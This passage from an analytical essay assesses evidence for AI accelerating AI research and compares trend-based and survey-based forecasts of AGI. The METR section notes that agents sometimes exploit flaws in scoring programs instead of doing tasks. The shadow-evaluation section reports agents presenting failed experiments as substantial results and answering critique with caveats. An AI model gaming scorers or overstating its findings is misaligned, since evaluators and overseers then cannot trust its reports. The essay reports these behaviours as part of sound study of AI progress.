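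Some measures of output suggest much larger gains. According to Anthropic figures that Cunningham and colleagues cite, the code each engineer merged per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review of the code has since become the constraint. This is an example of Amdahl's law, the rule from computer design that the slowest remaining step limits the gain from speeding up the others.

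AI agents' scores have also risen quickly on research tasks that a program can grade. In PostTrainBench, an agent receives a small language model and a fixed amount of time to improve it. Import AI (2026), Jack Clark's newsletter, reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 9.9% in September 2025, Opus 4.6 scored 23.2% in March 2026, and Opus 5 scored 34.1% by August. With a harness from the company Intology, Opus 5 reached 44.7%. But the agents didn't have to choose the problem or decide what would count as an improvement.

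Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* concedes that public benchmarks can't show how much AI is speeding up AI development, and says that direct evidence from inside the companies is needed. Their disclosures are patchy. In July OpenAI advertised that its GPT-5.6 Sol model had helped train a smaller model and saved researchers several weeks. The smaller model's 81-page safety document doesn't mention this help.

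### Two studies that the original authors rejected

That omission comes from the best independent test so far, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026). Kirgis and colleagues found two teams who had submitted papers to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet made them public, and gave each paper's central question to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. The agent had six days, $3,000 of credit for using the model, further credit for experiments, and access to the web. The teams then reviewed the agent's papers as they would conference submissions. Kirgis and colleagues call this a shadow evaluation.

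The agents did all the engineering without human help. But the researchers gave the agents' papers overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. They said the agents had chosen data and experiments without good reasons and had drawn conclusions that the evidence didn't support.

The logs show that the agents understood the questions and proposed directions much like the authors' own. But they tested these ideas on small or artificial datasets, found nothing, and presented the failure as a substantial result. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed course afterwards. When dozens of rounds of automated review found the papers not good enough, the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. They finished with hours to spare and more than half of the $3,000 unspent.

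Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that a machine had written the work, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. Reviewing at AI conferences is also inconsistent: when NeurIPS ran its process twice on the same submissions, the results implied that about half of the accepted papers would be rejected if reviewed again. But these reviewers had spent months on the questions, and one was certain of the verdict and the other confident.

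Kirgis and colleagues didn't ask other researchers to attempt the questions in six days, and the original teams took months. A human team might have failed too, which would explain the thin results but not why the agents stopped early with money left. A different harness doesn't seem to help much, since a repeat of one study with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own software had nearly all the same problems. Stronger models have come out since, and the failures may not last, so these results are better evidence about mid-2026 than about 2027.

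### Whether the feedback sustains itself yet

Cunningham and colleagues combine the growth model with what the companies have reported. Each extra point on Epoch AI's index has come with about a sixth more effective compute. If λ and β are equal, a one-point improvement must therefore raise research effort by about the same proportion to keep the loop going, and they put the threshold at 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so it would have had to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive than Opus 4.7 did.

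To estimate the actual figure, they use the 16-point gain from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, to Opus 4.8. Studies at the start of that period hadn't clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. By 2026, Anthropic's staff reported that Claude multiplied their output by about four. That is a gain of about 9% per point, compounded over 16 points. Reaching the threshold would have required a total gain of more than ninefold. They conclude that the feedback is not yet strong enough to sustain itself.

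The evidence favours the conclusion of Cunningham and colleagues but doesn't settle it, because their estimate could be wrong in either direction. They think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate. In a survey by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, and a twofold gain would mean only 4% per point. But Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate that algorithms improve 10-fold a year, not 3-fold. If that is right and research effort still tripled each year, λ would be about twice β and the threshold would fall to about 7%, below their estimate of the gain.

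The average also hides any recent change. If engineers had got the whole fourfold gain from the last 8 of the 16 points, the return would have been about 19% per point, well above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the return is rising, and they mention OpenAI's report that the share of its research computing power used for internal AI coding grew 100-fold in six months. But no company has published how it divides its research spending among people, experiments and running AI systems that do research. The GovAI researchers want governments to require companies to report this kind of information, and to place auditors inside those companies.

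The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, reached a similar view after more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter in July asking the US government to prepare ways to "pace" automated research. The institute found empirical support for rapid progress towards full automation, but said people know less about how much acceleration would follow.

### Faster progress on the wrong part

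Even a self-sustaining acceleration might not produce general reasoning. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad ones, which matter for the rest of the economy. The feedback loop needs only the narrow kind. AI could therefore keep getting better at programming, mathematics and making training more efficient while improving slowly at work that is harder to check.

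The loop could also stall inside AI research. Suppose training a model costs $100 million, half for a step that AI can improve and half for one that it can't. Even if AI made the first step free, training would still cost $50 million. Some steps also have little room for improvement. Software that already gets half of the possible speed from a chip can only become twice as fast. For such reasons, Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts," in which progress speeds up for a while and then slows.

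They also describe how a spurt could lead to broader progress. A narrow system trying to improve its benchmark score might discover an algorithm that learns from very few examples and keeps updating the model while people use it. That would supply the missing continual learning without anyone first having to understand general reasoning, just as general reasoning evolved in humans without anyone understanding it. But the benchmark would have to reward such an algorithm, and most benchmarks measure only what a model can already do when testing begins.

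### Research taste

Researchers use "taste" to mean the ability to choose worthwhile problems and promising approaches. Some of it seems to be within reach of current methods. Cunningham and colleagues cite Anthropic's comparison of decisions made by people and by Claude during AI research. Claude Mythos Preview made the better decision 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for models from 2025. Developers can train this ability because a laboratory runs thousands of experiments and learns fairly soon which ones were worth running.

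Choosing what to do in the next hour is much easier than choosing what to do for the next year. The agents in the shadow evaluations were quite good at proposing directions but bad at recognising that their evidence was too weak or that they should start again, even when reviewers told them so. Making such judgements well, on an unfamiliar problem with no known answer to check against, is a large part of what the critics mean by general reasoning.

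A machine might acquire such judgement in AI research alone, much as a good chemist may have no feel for politics. It would still fall short of general reasoning as the critics define it, but the route would work as its supporters hope. However, the machine would have very few examples to learn from. The field adopts a fundamentally new approach perhaps once in several years, and it may take years more to tell whether a rejected approach deserved a longer trial. A system that could learn good judgement from so few cases would already have much of the ability it was supposed to invent.

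So AI probably can't take over all of AI research without much of the general reasoning in dispute. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* describes Anthropic's version of the alternative, in which companies of 100 people do the work of 10,000 or more but people still set the direction. Anthropic thinks it is already on this path.

The work that people still do would then limit the speed of research. If they had to do a tenth of the work and the rest took no time, research would go at most ten times as fast. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) builds a model around this limit. The limit leaves out the computing power needed for training and experiments. In the model, greater efficiency gives a company more AI researchers on the same chips, while greater capability reduces the share of tasks that only people can do. More AI researchers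 bring research closer to the tenfold limit, but only greater capability can raise the limit, for instance to twentyfold if people's share fell to a twentieth.

A tenfold acceleration would still fit a decade of research into a year if there were enough chips for the experiments. Anthropic hadn't seen a sustained doubling by September. A shadow evaluation that the original authors accepted would be a better sign that the limit was rising than another increase in the share of work that Claude leads.

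## Forecasts made by extending measured trends

People who expect superintelligence soon often start by extending a trend that evaluators have measured for several years and estimating when it will reach a level they consider decisive. The best-known example is METR's chart of how long a task an AI agent can complete.

### How METR measures a time horizon

A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that it completes at a stated success rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method, which uses over a hundred automatically scorable tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR pays professionals with about five years' experience to attempt most of them, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times as a task's length. If one person takes one hour and another takes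 four, the task counts as two hours long.

The model then makes six attempts at each task, and METR fits a curve to the results:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

Here t is how long the task takes a person, h is the 50% horizon, and k sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, that chance is one half.

In February 2026 METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at 14.5 hours for 50% success and 63 minutes for 80%. Those two figures imply a k of about 0.53, a very gentle slope. On the same curve, the model would succeed at 58% of eight-hour tasks and 22% of tasks that take a working month. So the model fails some tasks much shorter than its horizon and completes some that are much longer.

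The horizon also doesn't measure how long a model can work unattended, since agents are typically several times faster than people at the tasks they complete. METR doesn't count a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could split them. Its idea of a long task is something like debugging a complicated system, where each repair reveals a new fault.

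| Model | Date | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 | at least 16 hours |

The first four values come from *Time Horizon 1.1*, which METR published in January 2026. In March it corrected a mistake in the curve fitting that had raised recent models' values by up to a fifth, so the value for Opus 4.6 is now about 12 hours. METR added Mythos Preview on 8 May and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. In June it said its figures for GPT-5.6 Sol were not robust. The chart is therefore of little use for judging models released after the spring of 2026.

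### From sixteen hours to a working month

A working month is about 167 hours, or 10.4 times as long as 16 hours, so reaching it takes 3.4 doublings. How long those take depends on which part of the past trend one extends. METR's January table gives a doubling time of 89 days since 2024 and 196 days over the whole series since 2019. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the UK AI Security Institute found a doubling time of 4.2 months for the 80% horizon, and Anthropic says roughly four months.

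The last column of the table below repeats the calculation for 80% success, which takes 7.3 doublings from Opus 4.6's 63 minutes.

| Doubling time | Growth per year | A month at 50% success | A month at 80% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 17 times | 10 months (early 2027) | 21 months (late 2027) |
| 4 months | 8 times | 13.5 months (spring 2027) | 29 months (mid-2028) |
| 196 days | 3.6 times | 22 months (early 2028) | 47 months (early 2030) |

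Every date in the table falls within five years, which is why the chart persuades so many people. But the dates are up to three years apart, and the choice of success rate matters about as much as the choice of trend. An employer might well want a success rate above 80%. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more tasks, including very short ones. Taken literally, the February curve for Opus 4.6 puts its 99% horizon at about nine seconds. That estimate isn't credible, but it shows that the 50% horizon is a poor measure of reliability.

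There are reasons to expect the trend to slow. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay on the January figures, puts recent growth at about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024. It predicts that growth will return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning makes up a sizable fraction of spending on computing power. It seems to have reached that level already, since the later stages of training now use as much computing power as pretraining. Even so, the current rate suggests AGI in about three years, according to the essay.

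METR compared trend curves for AI models released up to March 2025 and found that an exponential fitted much better than a straight line or a curve that reaches infinity by a finite date. METR can't rule out a curve that eventually levels off, because the early part of such a curve looks exponential. If such a curve were fitted, small differences in the data would put its ceiling almost anywhere.

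### Where the measurement gives out

Long tasks are expensive to build and to time, so METR has few of them. Suppose a suite contained only five tasks longer than 16 hours, and a model had a 50% chance of passing each. The model would have a 3 in 8 chance of an extreme score, passing either zero or one task, or four or five. Two evaluators could therefore test the same model and one could report a dramatic advance while the other reported a failure.

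The choice of tasks also affects the measured horizon. GPT-5's horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes on METR's original suite and 3 hours 34 minutes, more than 50% longer, on the new one.

Agents sometimes exploit a flaw in the scoring program instead of doing the task, which makes time horizons even harder to measure. METR flags suspicious attempts, and several people then decide how to score them. Suppose a model passes six of ten 16-hour tasks, two of them by exploiting the scorer. If the evaluator counts those two as passes, the success rate is 60%, and a curve as gentle as the one for Opus 4.6 gives a horizon of about 34 hours. If the evaluator counts them as failures, the rate is 40% and the horizon is about 7 hours. The difference is more than two doublings, or nine months of progress if the horizon doubles every four months.

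METR acknowledges that its tasks differ from ordinary work. Its contractors start each task with no background, like a new hire, so an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean that a model can do what an experienced employee does in a day. The tasks are also self-contained and have clear criteria for success. Agents did worse on messier tasks, and they do much worse when people judge the work as a whole instead of testing it automatically.

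The kind of task may matter more than its length. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates time horizons of months for programming jobs that are easy to check and need few new ideas, but only hours or days if the model must succeed 90% of the time. On such jobs a model can keep testing its work, an advantage Claude also had with Lean.

Naam makes the harshest criticism in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, where he compares the extrapolations with figures that OpenAI and Google have released about their own staff's use of AI. He reports that the length of real research tasks that OpenAI's models complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend implies. He attributes the gap to a selection effect, in which evaluators need tasks that a machine can mark and so leave out most of the messiness of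 real work.

Four months is a short period, and staff may hand over harder work as the models improve, which would hide some of the progress. Still, a forecast about AI doing research should match the observed results, and on Naam's evidence this one doesn't. He uses hardly any data from Anthropic because it hasn't published the same detail. That omission is important, since the most aggressive recent forecast relies mainly on evidence from Anthropic.

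### The AI Futures Project's model

That forecast comes from the AI Futures Project, a research group whose work goes much further than extending a single trend line. The group became famous for *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a story about how AI might develop from 2025 onwards, with one ending in which the companies race and another in which they slow down. In the story, AI takes over all coding at the start of 2027 and becomes superintelligent by the end of the year. The group later added a note clarifying that 2027 was the single year they considered most likely, but that their medians were somewhat later. The most likely year can easily fall before the median. For example, if 2027 has a 20% chance, no other year has more than 15%, and the later years add up to 70%, then 2027 is the most likely year, but the event will probably come after it.

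The group's forecasts now come from a simulation in which AI passes several milestones:

- An Automated Coder is an AI so good that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than give up using AI for coding.
- A Superhuman AI Researcher is the point at which the company would rather have only automated researchers than the best human team in the world without any AI.
- Top-Expert-Dominating AI is better than top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The group calls this AGI, which is a far higher bar than the median human.

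In the group's forecast, superintelligence is the last milestone and comes after the Automated Coder. The group originally estimated the Automated Coder's date by extending the trend in METR's time horizon. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026) admits that this method had huge weaknesses. Nobody knows what horizon an Automated Coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. People also disagree about whether each doubling of the horizon should take less time than the last, and the answer can move the forecast date by years.

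The group now gives most weight to "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. An uplift of 1 means no help at all, so the model tracks uplift minus 1 and assumes that it doubles at regular intervals. The time to an Automated Coder is then

doubling time × log₂((uplift needed − 1) / (uplift today − 1))

Daniel Kokotajlo's own estimates were an uplift of 2 in August, a doubling time of 5 months and a required uplift of 20. The amount by which uplift exceeds 1 must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which is 4.2 doublings and takes about 21 months. The other rows of this table change one of his numbers at a time.

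| Change to Kokotajlo's estimates | Months from August 2026 | Arrival |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21 | May 2028 |
| Uplift today is 4, as Anthropic's staff reported | 13 | September 2027 |
| Uplift today is 1.04, the bottom of METR's range | 44 | April 2030 |
| Doubling time is 3.5 months | 15 | November 2027 |
| Uplift needed is 32 | 25 | September 2028 |

The target uplift is a guess, but raising it from 20 to 32 adds only four months to the forecast. Present uplift affects the forecast far more, even though researchers can measure it today. METR's study found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, which METR thinks is too low because engineers who found AI most useful were less willing to take part. Anthropic's figure of 4 is self-reported, and Cunningham and colleagues consider it an overestimate. The two sources' figures produce forecasts two and a half years apart.

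A third method uses revenue. The leading developer's annual revenue has grown about tenfold for every 15 points on Epoch AI's index of capabilities, so the group extends that relation and guesses what a company's annual revenue would be when it first has an Automated Coder. The update acknowledges that revenue also depends on profit margins and on how much computing power a company reserves for its customers.

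Kokotajlo was struck that the horizon, uplift and revenue methods gave him nearly the same date. This agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the methods were independent, because he chose the parameters for all of them. The update acknowledges that the forecasters may have unintentionally favoured numbers that fitted their existing views, though they tried not to look at the results first.

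Once coding is automated, the simulation focuses on research taste. Better taste and more coding labour drive a feedback loop much like the one in Cunningham and colleagues' growth model. In August the group also began to simulate the training time for each new system, and very fast explosions became less likely.

The forecasters then adjust the results by hand. Brendan Halstead lowered the simulation's 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 to 60% because he thought it was too confident. Eli Lifland moved his dates later to allow for unknown mistakes. He had done the same in 2025, when an earlier model gave December 2028 for a superhuman coder and he forecast 2030. All the forecasts assume that companies go as fast as technically possible, so a deliberate pause would make the dates later.

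### Marking its own predictions

*AI 2027* is rare in making enough definite predictions to check. Sarma and colleagues complain that the field has almost no resolved forecasts from which to judge accuracy. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo found that measured progress had gone at about 65% of the pace *AI 2027* predicted. The mean was 75% when they counted every prediction separately instead of averaging by category.

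At 65% of the story's pace, the 21 months from its publication to January 2027 become about 32, and the 33 months to the end of 2027 become about 51. Progress from automatic coding to superintelligence would then run from late 2027 to the middle of 2029. They expected slower growth in computing power and staff to delay superintelligence further, not counting any help from AI itself.

By August the group had raised its estimate to between 70% and 90%. Uplift lagged far behind the other measures, partly because the group had lowered its estimate of how useful AI was at the start of the story. This is a serious weakness in an otherwise good record. The explosion depends on how much AI helps researchers, so a forecaster can be right about data centres and benchmark scores but still be wrong about the explosion.

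*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) offers some evidence that extending trends has not led people to expect too much. In March 2025, Todd projected existing trends to the end of 2026, and his numbers turned out too low. Like the grading, this evidence covers less than two years, and a method that does well over that span can still fail over five.

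### The November forecast

On 10 November the group changed its view sharply. METR had recently estimated, after looking inside Anthropic, that the company was progressing at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) converts this into a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI alone, roughly 2 to the power 0.8. By that measure, AI progress had moved from behind the *AI 2027* scenario to five months ahead of it.

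A 1.7-fold speed-up of all progress is a much bigger effect than making each employee 1.7 times as productive, because progress also depends on chips. In August, the chance of a speed-up this large by November was below 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of the simulation, the fastest one.

All the forecasters now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows AI development. Kokotajlo had previously given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The forecasters put the chance of Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028 between 35% and 65%.

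Lifland and colleagues support the new date with several simple extrapolations. Extending the recent improvement in research taste gives July or September 2027. Extending Anthropic's published figures for the share of research tasks at each level of automation gives late 2027. Extending the uplift people report gives mid-2028. They also reran the full simulation and kept only the runs in which AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold in November 2026. In the median of those runs, the Superhuman AI Researcher arrives in February 2027.

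That last result deserves the least trust. If an event seems to have happened despite a modeled probability below 4%, either something unlikely occurred, the measurement is off, or the model is wrong. Lifland and colleagues think the model was wrong, but they couldn't establish why. Filtering the runs still relies on that model and discards most of its output. The few remaining runs also typically include the assumption that AI's research taste had already reached the level of a median human researcher by September, which helps make February possible.

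METR's estimate was also imprecise, and it would not have been surprised by an overall acceleration anywhere from 1.3-fold to 3-fold. If AI caused 80% of the acceleration in each case, its own contribution would be between 1.2-fold and 2.4-fold, and the low end would be roughly consistent with the August model. The central figure of 1.7 is a little below 2, which fits Anthropic's statement in September that it had found no sustained doubling caused by AI. Still, one evaluator's rough estimate for one company changed the forecast more than anything else did.

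In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz agrees with the direction of the change but puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline when it is only a possibility. He also asks why anybody needed METR to confirm what the companies had been saying for months, which is a fair question about a forecast that moved so far in under three months.

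The update came out ten days before the Riemann proof, so it doesn't account for the proof. The proof wouldn't automatically change the simulation's dates anyway, because the simulation's inputs are things like uplift, revenue and computing power. Someone would have to decide that the proof justified changing one of them.

A week after the proof, Kokotajlo debated the economist Ege Erdil on a podcast, with the same charts and proof available to both. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reports that Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027. Kokotajlo gave a more than 50% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI more competent than any human expert. Erdil put that chance at about 20%, and his median forecast for full automation was 2040.

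### What the companies extrapolate

The companies make similar forecasts using simpler methods. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that if the trend in time horizons holds, AI could in 2027 be capable of tasks that take a person weeks. This is the calculation above with a four-month doubling time, and it has the same weaknesses.

Anthropic has also predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027, a bolder claim that doesn't follow from the chart. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives the company some credit for making a prediction at all, but criticizes it for wording the prediction too loosely to test and naming no intermediate steps. The essay then restates the prediction in a testable form and judges it unlikely to come true.

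In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. Its next target is an automated AI researcher by March 2028, though a target like this partly reflects what a company intends to spend money on. According to Help Net Security, more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed still needed a person to step in. OpenAI therefore counted tasks as completed even when a person had helped, whereas METR's tests allow no help.

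Mowshowitz reports in *AI #197* that OpenAI has since shared the perplexity of its base models over time and suggested it as another way to track progress. Perplexity is the loss from the scaling formula, converted into an effective number of choices for the next token. Calculating it doesn't require timing human experts or finding harder tasks as models improve, but like the loss, it measures prediction rather than reasoning.

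### Where the forecasts assume general reasoning

None of these trends measures general reasoning, yet the AI Futures Project's forecast ends with a system that must have it. Anyone who examines the forecast's model can find the points where general reasoning is introduced.

One of them is the curve for coding, an S-shaped curve in which the share of coding tasks that AI can do rises with capability. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* explains that the model's designers set the top of the curve above 100% because a top of exactly 100% would always leave some important tasks for people, which they find unrealistic. They may be right, but they are relying on judgement rather than measurement.

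If no more than 90% of coding could be automated, the tenfold limit on automated research would apply to coding too, and no amount of computing power would produce an Automated Coder. Uplift could still grow on schedule for a while, from 2 to 3 to 5 to 9, before anyone noticed the limit.

The forecasting model's second assumption is that AI's research taste will surpass that of the best human researchers. Halstead cites preliminary results from P-Zero Research in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts at judging research, though the tasks had answers the testers could verify. The forecasting model has no separate term for recognising that a whole approach has failed, which agents did badly in the shadow evaluations by Kirgis and colleagues.

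The largest leap is from an AI that is superhuman at AI research to one that beats top experts at virtually everything. In the simulation, an AI makes this leap by moving further up a single scale of effective compute. The August update itself calls the idea that one number determines capability "increasingly fraught". A single scale can't represent Cunningham and colleagues' distinction between narrow and broad capabilities, so it can't represent a machine that keeps improving at AI research without becoming general.

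A participant in *Do confident short timelines make sense?* argues that AGI requires the ability to come up with ideas in the first place, and that language models lack it. The debate predates the mathematical results of 2026, which make that denial harder to maintain because Claude proposed the √X lifts. But Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* raises the possibility that models will solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding, which no trend in coding speed could rule out.

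Supporters can reasonably reply that other abilities may be following the same trend at an earlier stage. METR found similar exponential growth in other fields, though horizons were at very different levels, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to span several orders of magnitude. If a field's horizons are a thousand times shorter than software's, it is about ten doublings behind, so at four months per doubling it would reach today's software horizon in about 40 months.

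This reply works for fields where someone can set a task, time a person doing it and score the result. METR can only time tasks that people have finished, so it has no human time to plot for a problem on which a whole field is stuck.

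## Forecasts made by asking experts and forecasters

People who doubt that superintelligence is near usually rely on judgement instead of trends. They cite surveys that pool estimates from AI researchers, or from people with good forecasting records, of when some milestone will be reached. This method works even when there is no data to plot. The dates are mostly a decade or more later than the AI Futures Project's, but the milestones differ, and some of the answers contradict each other.

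### Whether scaling is enough

In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), one of the field's main scientific societies, published a survey of 475 people, mostly academics. *Startups and academics clash* (Barfield, 2025) reports that over three-quarters of them agreed that "scaling up current approaches" was unlikely to produce AGI. This is one of the results sceptics quote most often, but it doesn't include a date.

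Reasoning models were then about six months old, so respondents may have disagreed about what counted as a current approach. The finding is also less controversial than it sounds, since Genewein and colleagues report much the same consensus. Someone who expects AGI in 2029 from a language model with a new kind of memory could have agreed with the majority.

In October 2026, the news site Cybernews polled 103 researchers who had written or contributed to papers on AI. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), 52.4% of them thought that AGI needed a fundamental breakthrough, and 66% thought that AGI already existed or would arrive within five years. At least 18% must therefore have held both views. The sample is too small to represent the field, but it shows that researchers can doubt that scaling is enough and still expect AGI soon.

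Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, suggested to Barfield that academics and company leaders differ partly because people who are optimistic about present methods are more likely to join the companies scaling them up. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) found a similar divide in interviews with 25 researchers in August and September 2025, with academics more sceptical of explosive growth than staff at leading AI companies. Company staff see unpublished results, but they also have a financial reason to be optimistic, so neither group is a neutral sample.

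### The AI Impacts survey

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, surveys researchers, mainly about when they expect "high-level machine intelligence", defined as the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The group tells them to assume that science continues without major disruption.

AI Impacts ran its latest survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) gives the details. AI Impacts emailed invitations to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published at six leading venues in 2023. About 10% responded, and 1,580 people remained after it removed those it had invited by mistake.

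| Asked in | 50% date, every task | Years away | 50% date, every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 | |
| 2022 | 2059 | 37 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 24 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 18 | 2098 |

AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) asked some respondents for the years by which the milestone would reach certain probabilities, and others for its probability by certain years. To get these dates, AI Impacts fitted a curve to each person's answers, averaged the curves and found the year in which the average reached 50%.

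This can make the result sensitive to who answers. Suppose 51% of respondents are sure that the machines will arrive in the 2030s and the other 49% are sure that they will arrive in the 2070s. The pooled date is about 2040. If the split were 49 to 51, the date would jump to the 2070s. Real answers are more spread out, so the effect is milder, but missing groups still matter. Portfolio notes that researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the six venues.

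In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the survey's leader argues that people underrate how robust the survey is, perhaps partly because the group had described its methods too briefly. In 2023 the group checked response rates and found them similar across most categories of researcher. That is reassuring about those categories, but within each one, people who think AI is moving fast might still be more or less willing to answer than others.

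Sarma and colleagues, in their review for RAND, mention another bias, the moving horizon. In a small dataset of old predictions, forecasters tended to put AGI 15 to 25 years away regardless of when they were asked. The last two rounds of the AI Impacts survey fall within that range, but the 2016 round doesn't, so respondents haven't simply been repeating the same number of years.

The gap between the last two dates in each row is harder to justify. Occupations consist of tasks, so a machine that did every task better and more cheaply than people could do every occupation. The date for occupations should therefore be no later than the date for tasks, but in the latest round it is 56 years later. AI Impacts says its two questions always get very different answers. Mowshowitz, in *AI Impacts Survey*, asks whether respondents really expect people to have machines that are better at everything,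 including AI research, and leave them effectively unused for generations.

Sarma and colleagues attribute part of the gap to the time deployment takes, but the survey asks when occupations will become fully automatable, not when employers will automate them. More likely, respondents picture a surgeon or a teacher when they read "occupation" and something smaller when they read "task". Whatever the reason, at least one of the two dates doesn't reflect what respondents would say if they thought the question through. Anyone who quotes only 2042 or only 2098 is choosing between them without any basis in the survey.

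### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel

The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly surveys AI scientists, people in industry, economists and policy researchers. It also puts the same questions to superforecasters, people with unusually good records on short-term questions about world events. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers a round held from 20 April to 11 May 2026. The respondents included 264 experts and superforecasters who had also taken part in the first round in the summer of 2025.

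For this question, AGI meant a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

- It can outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in the job. The comparison is with how people performed in 2025.
- Running it costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

The institute asked how likely it was that more than half of the panelists would agree, before 2100, that such a system existed, and when this would happen if it did. The median expert gave an 80% probability and the year 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, and their median year was 2047.

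The panel's 50% date for AGI falls in the late 2050s if we include the 20% chance that no majority agrees before 2100 that AGI has arrived. The often-quoted date of 2050 leaves out that possibility. Multiplying by the remaining 80% gives an overall chance of about 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. The calculation is rough because it combines medians from separate questions, but it suggests the panel was more sceptical than the 2050 date implies.

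Asking about agreement biases forecasts in the other direction. Panelists might argue for years after the system existed, and a company might keep it for internal use instead of selling it. In either case, the forecast date would be later than the date the system first worked.

Questions of this kind are also easy to misreport. According to a commenter under *Introducing LEAP*, the post that announced the panel, the institute corrected its report after criticism from the blogger titotal and others. The institute had asked what share of panelists would say in 2030 that AI had followed a "rapid" scenario, and the experts' average answer was 23%. The report presented this as a 23% probability of rapid progress. But someone could expect 23% of the panel to choose "rapid" and still be almost certain that most would not. The AGI question avoids this mistake because its answer is the probability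 of a majority.

### Metaculus and the question that moved backwards

Metaculus is a website where anyone can enter forecasts and revise them later. It combines the forecasts and scores people once the answer is known. Under a good scoring rule, people do best by reporting what they believe. One such rule sets the penalty as the square of the difference between the forecast and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If you think an event has a 30% chance, you can expect a penalty of 0.21 if you say so and 0.25 if you say 10% to sound sceptical.

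Sarma and colleagues say that Metaculus is well calibrated on short-term questions, meaning that events given a 30% chance happen about 30% of the time. They doubt that this carries over to AGI, because those forecasts may not be scored for decades and forecasters have no similar events to practise on.

Markets that use real money can also understate the probability of distant events. Suppose a contract pays $1 in 2050 if AGI exists by then, and traders could earn 4% a year elsewhere. Even a trader who was certain of AGI would pay only about 39 cents now, because 39 cents invested elsewhere would grow to $1 by 2050, so the price would look like a 39% probability. Sarma and colleagues add that a rich trader could move the price in a market with few participants, and that some traders own shares in AI companies.

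The median date for AGI on Metaculus moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026, according to Sarma and colleagues. On 26 July 2026, the site showed October 2032, based on about 1,900 forecasters. It showed August 2028 for "weakly general AI", an easier milestone. Around 2024, forecasters had expected that milestone in about 2026 or 2027, so the date moved later while AI systems improved a great deal.

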